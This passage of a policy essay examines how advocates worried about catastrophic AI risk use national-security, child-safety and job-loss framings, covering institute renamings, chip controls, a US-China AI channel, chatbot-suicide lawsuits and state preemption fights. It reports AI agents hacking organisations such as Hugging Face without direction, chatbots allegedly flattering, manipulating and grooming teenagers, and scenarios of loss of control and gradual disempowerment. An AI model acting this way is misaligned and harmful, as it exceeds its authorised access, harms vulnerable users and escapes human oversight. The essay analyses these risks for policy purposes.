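Government evaluators test some powerful models for dangers that the deepfake laws do not cover, and since 2025 British and American officials have justified that work mainly on national security grounds. Advocates can use the same frame in two ways. They can make the *weapons argument*, that attackers might use AI to design a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid, or the *China argument*, that the United States must beat China in AI.

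The weapons argument is already partly about catastrophic AI risk, which includes misuse. It is also relevant to loss of control. A model that can break into a company's systems for a criminal may also do so without a criminal directing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Evaluators who measure hacking skill therefore learn something about both dangers. Messages about weapons also outscored messages about extinction in the American ranking.

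A government persuaded that the danger is China building the most powerful systems first can respond by slowing China down or by speeding up its own companies. Speeding them up might mean dropping the tests that the advocate wanted.

### Securitization

In the 1990s Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and other scholars of international relations developed the theory of *securitization*. They argued that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, and the audience accepts the claim. Responsibility then tends to move from ordinary politics to security institutions, and emergency powers become easier to justify. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. Researchers have applied it to migration, disease and climate change.

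If the concern is human extinction, a superintelligence built in California is as alarming as one built in Beijing. But the national security frame is about the nation's survival, so a powerful system under the nation's own control may look like protection. An advocate who persuades security officials that AI is extremely powerful therefore can't assume they will share her view of what needs protecting.

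### Chip exports

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, saying China could use them for military purposes. The Commerce Department has since extended the controls. On 16 November 2026 it announced a rule to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

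Companies need large numbers of these chips to train the most capable models, so the controls could reduce catastrophic risk by slowing one of the two leading countries. They could also give American developers time to be careful without falling behind, though export rules do not require them to use the time that way.

Other decisions suggest that the aim is to keep ahead of China without limiting how powerful AI becomes. The U.S. Department of Commerce has allowed G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It justified the sales as promoting "continued American AI dominance". Head Topics reports that President Trump has also suggested that China could buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. The delay makes sense if the goal is to keep a lead,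 but less sense if the fear is what can be done with the chips, since they will be as powerful in 2029 as they are now.

AI safety advocates probably deserve little credit or blame for these controls. Governments restricted exports of military technology long before anyone campaigned about AI catastrophe, and these ones had an ordinary military rationale.

### The institutes drop "Safety"

The national security frame had a clearer effect on the government bodies that test AI models. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out four early priorities for the new institute: uses of AI for weapons and cybercrime, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the weakness of existing safeguards, and loss of control. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised to explore "all the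 risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity "losing control of AI completely".

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's announcement, said the new name was meant to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and was to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with its 2023 remit, which included evaluating biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

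Loss of control stayed in the institute's remit but became less visible. The announcement did not mention it. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this. He also wrote that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations". Much like a campaigner using a bridging frame, the government put weapons and crime in the headline and the less familiar danger in a longer document. This approach would probably pass the onion test, because the letter is public and the announcement did not deny the risk.

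People who worry about bias lost the most. Kyle replied that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, but the government's specialist evaluators of advanced AI would no longer concentrate on it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, raised a further objection in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). It said the link with the defence laboratory signalled a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security, where the systems' vulnerability to cyberattack is a threat.

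The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", which comes close to accusing the institute's supporters of a bait-and-switch. But he also appealed to national security in his own plan. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says CAISI's tasks include evaluating "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", looking for hidden malicious behaviour in rivals' AI systems, opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation and securing US dominance of international standards.

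The statement does not mention loss of control. The word "demonstrable" also makes that risk harder to include, since the clearest demonstration would be an accident. Evaluators could still argue that a model has demonstrated a risk if it deceives its testers, but Lutnick's list does not explicitly instruct them to look for it.

In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) sees a shift from reducing long-term risks to innovation, speed and global competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group, MacKenzie is more hopeful, saying that the institute's "core mission" continues under a new name. The tasks support Carvao on priorities, but MacKenzie's view also has some merit, because an administration hostile to "safety" could have closed the institute.

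### The Super Intelligence Force and the channel to Beijing

The national security frame reached the top of the US government on 4 October 2026, when President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and uses it for AI in general, whereas researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than humans. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the Force would coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protect the interests of all Americans.

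Clayton described similar priorities, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," as quoted in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It will also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response.

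Securitization theory fits the choice of leader better than the Force's powers. An intelligence chief now leads the work alongside the Pentagon's chief technology officer. But of the other two leaders, one runs the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and the other runs the federal personnel office. Clayton's recommendations must also rely on existing legal authorities, so the Force has brought no emergency powers so far.

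The agreement with China came a week and a half earlier, after Xi Jinping visited Washington. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

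When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi also called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state outlet Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

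The channel could matter a great deal if an AI system attacked Chinese networks without orders, since Beijing might otherwise mistake the attack for an American operation. But a government can only share what it knows, and Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Chinese regulators have recently demanded safety tests and protections against loss of control, but China divides oversight among several agencies and has no central body like CAISI. Lee and Hedlin conclude that companies in both countries do not yet provide the information the channel would need.

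### The racing objection

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think their allies should avoid the national security frame. They argue that officials who hear that AI could be as powerful as a nuclear arsenal will want to get it first. This risk was present from the start. In the foreword to DSIT's plan for the British institute, the minister responsible compared the release of ChatGPT to the Soviet satellite launch that set off the space race, calling it "a Sputnik moment for humanity".

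Trump's conduct in 2026 fits this objection. He had asked American companies not to slow down, and before Xi's visit he said he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. After the summit he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

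But this does not show that warnings caused the race. AI companies promise enormous profits and military advantages, which would tempt governments even if nobody had warned them about extinction. Mint also notes that Trump has consistently dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. He seems to have accepted that AI is powerful, but not that it is dangerous to its owner. That is still a problem for advocates, because officials who hear both claims may believe only one.

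The reply to the objection is that security officials can do things nobody else can. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because these need very sensitive knowledge. An academic, for example, can't check a model's advice on nerve agents against classified research. Security agencies also have experience with accidents, hostile actors and secret negotiations with rivals, which could help if an AI system got out of control.

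Testing in the United States supports part of this reply. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The administration wanted companies to move faster, but it was still examining their models before release. The national security framing may well have helped testing continue, though nobody can know what would have happened under the old name.

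The testing has serious limits. The agreements are voluntary, and the announcement covers national security capabilities without mentioning loss of control. Lee and Hedlin put the centre's annual budget at $15 million, about a sixth of its British counterpart's, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the centre's director resigned after three months. In October 2026, after the centre had been renamed again to include "Super Intelligence", the administration reportedly planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

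The government can also use security powers against a company quickly. Financial Express reports that in June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic after a dispute involving its models and the Pentagon. This suggests the government could act against a developer in an emergency, but not that it would stop a system it wanted for itself.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the national security frame has led to tests, a review of incident reporting and a channel for talks with Beijing. None of these prevents a company from building a system it cannot control. The reply to the racing objection is right about access and expertise, but the objection is a better guide to what the US government does when caution would slow it down. Bessent even treated the US lead as a condition for talks. In May he doubted that there would be any discussions with China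 on AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

### Arguing only from Chinese advantage

Advocates who make the weapons argument usually believe it. They may worry more about loss of control than about terrorists, but they can sincerely argue that the risk of an engineered pandemic is reason enough to test models.

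The China argument is harder for an advocate to make sincerely if she thinks superintelligence would be disastrous whoever built it. Suppose she tells a senator only that China must not build it first. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a law requiring strict tests of American models would cut the chance that anyone builds an uncontrollable system from 20% to 10%, but raise the chance that China builds superintelligence first from 20% to 35%. The senator sees only the 15-point increase in the risk he was told about, so he votes against the tests. If she had also told him that an uncontrollable system could kill Americans wherever it was built, he could have weighed that increase against the 10-point drop in the other risk, and might have decided that extinction was much worse than China building superintelligence first.

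Her argument would also fail the disclosure test, because senators who backed chip controls to help America win would have good reason to feel deceived if they learned that she hoped America would stop too. She is also insincere by Schwartzman's standard, because she doesn't believe an American victory would make anyone safe.

She could still talk about China honestly. She could tell the senator that she fears an uncontrolled system from either country, that chip controls might allow time to reach an agreement, and that the extra time would help little if American companies used it to go faster. She could also argue for protecting American models from theft, since a stolen model would help China catch up and put a dangerous system in more hands. The senator might care only about the first reason, but acting on it would not conflict with the second.

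## Child safety

The leaflet about a fourteen-year-old in the opening example was invented, but it resembles a real case. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. According to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, she later testified to a Senate committee that chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed her son, that one had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, and that it had not directed him to help when he disclosed suicidal thoughts.

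Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had first used ChatGPT for homework, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued its developer, OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and encouraged him to end his life. Matthew says that Adam mentioned suicide 250 to 270 times over seven months and that ChatGPT mentioned it about 1,300 times, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*.

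OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" or "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. The Raines and the company were still in litigation in August 2026.

The parents have their own aims, which advocates who tell their stories should know. Garcia has said she could see other families heading for the same disaster. The Raines want state and federal rules on how chatbots talk to people, and Matthew Raine objects above all to *AI companionship*, in which a chatbot presents itself as a friend. He told CBS News that this should be the top issue in AI, ahead of jobs and data centres' energy use, and did not mention human extinction.

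Some parents' demands overlap with those of people who fear an AI catastrophe. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026, have sued OpenAI. They want the company to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). A researcher worried about losing control of AI might also ask for independent verification, but would want it to cover more than children's safety.

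### What failed in the chatbots

The lawsuits allege, but have not proved, that the systems agreed with vulnerable users, imitated affection and kept talking when they should have directed the user to help. The strongest evidence about the systems is what OpenAI did afterwards. It says it has trained ChatGPT to recognise possible self-harm from context, calm the conversation and refuse to give details. On 13 February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o, which critics considered too agreeable, from its consumer app. Both steps suggest that OpenAI saw room to improve how its models behaved, though neither is an admission that ChatGPT caused a death.

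OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*. The estimate does not measure how many of these people the chatbot harmed or helped.

The comparison with catastrophe depends on whether OpenAI was unable to control its model or chose not to. Matthew Raine calls the chatbot's fake empathy "a design choice". The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, develop this argument in another lawsuit, which alleges that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from the medication that controlled her seizures. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers point out that OpenAI's public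 rulebook for its models makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users can't override, but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI knew how to protect her and did not.

If they are right, the failure came from OpenAI's priorities, as it would in a catastrophe where a company releases a dangerous system because caution would cost it money. Liability or an audit could address both. But a firm written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI may have been unwilling to set the rule and also unable to make the model follow it over months of conversation. If so, the technical problem would be closer to the one that researchers fear in more capable systems.

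The resemblance to loss of control is limited. The families complain that the chatbots went along with users or drew them in, which doesn't require the systems to have had plans of their own. OpenAI could also retrain its models and withdraw GPT-4o, although it withdrew the model ten months after Adam Raine's death. In the worst loss-of-control scenarios, the system resists correction, or the first failure leaves nobody able to correct it. Advocates can fairly cite these deaths as evidence that companies release systems without adequate control over their behavior, but it would be an exaggeration to say that ChatGPT had already escaped OpenAI's control.

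### The 2025 vote on state AI laws

Concern for children had its largest effect on catastrophic risk in a vote about state regulation of AI in general. In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. This was an attempt at *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee and a principal sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate. It would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some state child safety laws. She then withdrew her support because she thought the wording would still let technology companies exploit children and artists, and she wanted Congress to pass its own protections before blocking state ones. She proposed an amendment to remove the ban,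 which the Senate passed 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

Child protection achieved less than the size of the majority suggests. Some senators cared more about states' powers, and others, including Cruz himself, joined once the ban had clearly lost. But Blackburn's withdrawal ended the compromise that might have saved the ban. Her concern was also more than a pretext. In 2026 she and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal refused to support a House version of their bill because it lacked a "duty of care", according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. This duty would legally require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent specified harms to children.

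The ban would have covered state laws on AI generally, so removing it also protected laws on catastrophic risk. That September, California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing such risks. Blackburn could help make this possible without believing in an AI catastrophe or being misled, because she and the advocates of SB 53 both needed states to keep their power to legislate.

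### What a child-safety exemption gives up

A ban on AI laws would face fewer opponents if it exempted child-safety laws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55 senators oppose a ban, 30 of them mainly to protect children. An exemption that satisfies those 30 leaves only 25 opponents, and the ban passes. An advocate who relied on concern for children to protect laws on catastrophic risk would then lose most of her coalition, because those 30 senators got what they asked for.

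Preemption returned in several forms after the 2025 vote. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years while requiring twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

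In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to capture only the most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo third-party audits or report incidents. It would leave states free to protect minors.

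The exemption for minors partly undercuts the industry's argument for preemption, that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, gives an example from online safety. He complains that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. The exemption would leave states free to pass more such laws. If Congress can accept that inconvenience for the sake of children, supporters of preemption need another reason to oppose separate state rules on catastrophic risk.

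The powers states would lose matter more for catastrophe than the ones they would keep, because the three areas include several transferable measures. A state could still require a chatbot company to protect suicidal teenagers, but it could not add its own rule that the company report a model's attempt to break out of a test environment.

Whether this is a loss depends on what Congress offers in exchange. A pathogen designed with AI would cross state lines, and one strong federal law could reduce the risk more than several state laws. But a weak federal law that blocks stronger state ones would leave the country worse protected. Trahan has since proposed avoiding this choice by letting states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one, a rule known as *floor preemption*, in her outline of 19 November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*,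 relay a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, but Democrats will control the House from January, so Trahan may proceed without him.

### Utah's HB 286

In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, tried to put both aims in one law. His bill, HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and placed its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. These developers would have had to publish a safety plan for their models and a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued, according to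 Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Fiefia withdrew it, and it died without a Senate floor vote. In June he beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back next session as a senator. Sponsoring it evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him, though they may have chosen him for other reasons.

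The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, a hostile article, accused the bill's supporters of using child safety as "window dressing" for rules aimed at large AI companies. It reported that the advocacy group Encode AI gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 five days before he introduced the bill, and that another group, the Secure AI Project, commissioned a poll showing 91% support among Republicans. It traced some of the groups' money and staff to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI catastrophe. Parents had testified for the bill about chatbots that harmed their children.

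The article is openly partisan, and a donation made before a bill does not show that the donor bought the bill. But the accusation deserves an answer, because the bill did much more than protect children. It also required child protection plans only from large developers, so a small company could have offered teenagers a dangerous companion chatbot without writing one. This is a *mismatch*, a gap between the harm a campaign advertises and what its proposed policy would do about that harm. The mismatch was only partial, since OpenAI, whose chatbot Adam Raine used, is a large developer.

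Fiefia has not hidden the bill's wider purpose. According to Keith, he said at a panel in Washington in December 2026 that under the bill AI companies would have to make their safety protocols public, tell the state about incidents and shield whistleblowers on their staff. The bill's title refers to transparency, not children, and legislators could read the duties on frontier developers in its text. A parent who learned from his description that the bill covered other dangers would have little reason to feel deceived by him.

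That does not clear everyone who campaigned for the bill. The Dossier also claims that Encode presented opposition to it as an "attack on children". If so, the message was unfair, because a legislator could support the child protection plan and oppose the rest. The disclosure test would require asking the parents who testified whether they knew that the groups beside them had other priorities, and whether they minded, because Fiefia's remarks in December don't establish what anyone told them in February.

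He also told the panel that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. By that division, much of HB 286 would fall to the federal government. His defence is that states have stepped in because Congress has not acted. He opposed a three-year freeze on state laws because, he said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

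Combining the two aims in one bill exposed the child protection plan to opposition that a separate bill might have avoided. When the White House objected to the bill as a whole, the parents lost the child protections too. Safety groups expose parents to this risk when they combine the parents' demands with their own, which is a reason to ask the parents first.

### The case against narrow fixes

The opposite choice is to legislate for children alone. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues in *AI & Child Safety* that this would waste a rare opportunity. Writing after the Raines sued OpenAI, he warns that legislators could settle for age checks and child-specific modes, after which the pressure for broader rules would fade.

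Leicht's first objection is that age checks do not work well. Children lie about their age, borrow adults' accounts or move to less careful services, and downloads of tools that disguise a user's location rose sharply when Britain's Online Safety Act took effect. His second, more original objection is that weak checks shift blame from companies to children and parents. Once a law requires age checks, a company can respond to a child's death by saying that its system worked and the child or the parents evaded it. He therefore expected AI companies to support narrow laws.

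He would rather use the attention to ask how society should govern persuasive systems that people of all ages rely on. He favours having legislators set safety goals and license private organisations to work out how companies should meet them. He says he is unsure which policy would be best, but warns against writing rules around today's chatbots or adopting tests that companies can pass without making their systems safer.

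Leicht's claim that age limits "really work nowhere" is too strong. Australia banned social media for children under 16, and many teenagers there reportedly still get access, but a check that kept out only a third of children would still protect that third. His argument about political attention doesn't depend on the checks being useless, because legislators would have even less reason to go on to broader rules if a check worked perfectly for children.

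Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* describes measures that could both protect children and reduce frontier risks. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, lobbied for a California bill whose original version would have required a safety audit of AI products. Danny Weiss, its chief advocacy officer, compared the audit to crash-testing a car seat before selling it. He thinks testers who ask what harm a product does, and how to stop it, would find dangers to other people as well as children.

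Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of technology at the London School of Economics, contrasts regulating harms with regulating how companies design products. Her distinction helps show which child safety measures also apply to other AI risks, since rules about how companies test and document their models can cover more dangers than rules triggered by a user's age.

Even a shared audit would need separate methods for child safety and catastrophic risk. Testers usually look for dangerous behaviour by *red teaming*, or trying to provoke it. *Position: Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* notes that legal and ethical limits on handling child sexual abuse material restrict both red teaming and checks of training data. An auditor who can test a model's knowledge of pathogens may therefore be unable to test in the same way whether it produces such material, and a good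 result on one test is not evidence about the other risk.

### Why campaigners still want rules for children

Child-safety campaigners also have good reasons to want narrow rules. Weiss calls age assurance, which covers methods of establishing a user's age, "the linchpin to most regulatory issues when it comes to kids". A company can't give children stricter settings unless it knows which users are children or gives those settings to everyone. Many adults would resent a chatbot that stopped after two hours, and a rule for all users would face stronger free-speech objections.

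Children may also be easier to mislead. *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*, in The Western Journal, says the office of Blake Moore, a Republican congressman, cites an American Psychological Association report that found young people less likely than adults to check what a chatbot tells them. A parent whose child already uses a companion chatbot has little reason to wait until Congress agrees on how to regulate all powerful models. If a safety group asks her to hold out for a broader bill, it is asking her to accept a risk to her child in order to reduce a danger she may not believe in.

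Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, would put specific rules for children inside a general federal requirement for transparency and audits. He told Transformer he worries that separate laws for each risk would place competing demands on companies. His design is probably the best one, but it depends on passing a general law, and US legislators have so far found children's rules easier to pass.

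### Companion-chatbot laws in California and Congress

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, passed in 2025. It required companies to remind users that they were talking to a chatbot and to take certain precautions with users they knew were minors. Hours after signing it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter bill that Common Sense Media had supported. By then, that bill no longer included an audit. It would have kept chatbots from anyone under 18 unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. Newsom feared that the bill could amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors.

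On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. It replaces SB 243's rules for minors with much longer ones, most of which apply from 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* sets them out. Companies must establish users' ages or give everyone the protections for children. They must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and have a plan for responding to suicidal users. By default, children can use a chatbot for no more than two hours a day. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively, claiming to be conscious or expressing romantic interest in them.

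Adam's Law brings back independent audits, with the first due by January 2029 and another every two years. The audits cover only child safety, but auditors will gain experience examining chatbots, and companies will have to show they can steer their models' output over long conversations. A later law could extend the audits to other dangers.

OpenAI publicly supported Adam's Law on the day Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). This fits Leicht's prediction that companies would back laws limited to children. However, the law requires more than the age checks he had in mind, and its risk assessments and audits make it harder for a company to blame the child.

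The main federal proposal, the GUARD Act, is narrower. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18 and require companies to verify ages. It would also make it a crime to offer chatbots that solicit self-harm by minors or engage them in sexually explicit conversations. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, after parents had described what happened to their children. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that senators first narrowed the bill to require age verification only for companion chatbots, not for AI systems in general. Alex Padilla, a Democrat, voted for it but worried about the security of the data companies would collect.

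The committee formally reported the bill on 11 May. The published text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), lists Blackburn among its sponsors. The bill must still pass the full Senate and the House. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

| Measure | Status | Main protection for children | Duties aimed at catastrophic risk |
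|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law (California) | Signed; most duties begin July 2027 | Risk assessments, default limits, independent audits | None |
| GUARD Act (federal) | Awaiting a Senate vote | Ban on companion chatbots for under-18s | None |
| HB 286 (Utah) | Withdrawn; sponsor plans to reintroduce it | Child protection plans from large developers | Safety plans and incident reports |

Two sponsors of the narrow federal bill, the GUARD Act, have also taken up other dangers. In October 2026, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to make developers liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking by their AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* says the bill would apply to developers who knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack. Such liability would be directly relevant to loss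 of control.

This counts against Leicht's fear that a bill for children would use up legislators' interest, but it is weak evidence that child safety led them to the wider issue. AI agents had attacked real organisations that summer, which alone could explain the new bill. Hawley also had not adopted the advocates' main concern, that AI threatens humanity's existence. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he said at a hearing on 30 September that he did not know whether it does. He wanted companies to pay for the damage their products cause, which is also what the Raines are seeking in court.

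## Job loss

Campaigns about jobs, like warnings of catastrophe, are mainly about harm that people expect, while campaigns about children start from deaths that have already happened. Some researchers also think that mass job loss could itself lead to a catastrophe. If they are right, advocates who campaign on jobs are still addressing catastrophic risk.

### From lost work to lost control

One argument is that a company whose systems could replace most office workers could probably replace its own AI researchers too. The systems would then design their successors, perhaps faster than people could check them, and people could lose control of them.

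This argument could fail at several points. A system might do most office jobs well and still be poor at choosing which experiment to run. Experiments also take time and computing power, however quickly a system can design them, and developers could use some of the extra research effort to make their systems safer. Because AI researchers work on computers, companies could also automate their jobs first, while nurses and electricians still have work. In that case, a campaign that waited for mass unemployment would start too late.

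In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a longer argument that does not require any AI system to rebel. They observe that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US national output, and consumers, most of whom earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. States also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

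Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to harder ones. An AI system that did nearly all mental work better than people would leave few jobs for them to move to, and strikes would lose their force. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much like a state funded by oil. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become permanent and might end in human extinction, because AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials.

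Employers might keep hiring because AI makes their workers more productive or because customers prefer to deal with people. Kulveit and colleagues present one simple model in which wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before full automation. Their argument could therefore be right even if wages are healthy today, and a weak job market for graduates would not confirm it.

People without work could also live on government payments or income from shares. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and call the result "relative disempowerment", in which people are comfortable but have less and less say in what the economy does. It is less clear whether they would also lose their say in politics. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet politicians court them, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. But neither example shows what would happen in a society that needed almost nobody's work, because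 pensioners live in a society that still needs other people's work, and Norway already had strong democratic institutions.

People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He expects people to act on what they believe is coming, as depositors do when they fear that a bank will fail. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. Campaigns about jobs have a larger role in Jedlička's account, because they are an early form of the resistance he describes, but he thinks the conflict could itself be among the worst disruptions.

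### The evidence on young workers

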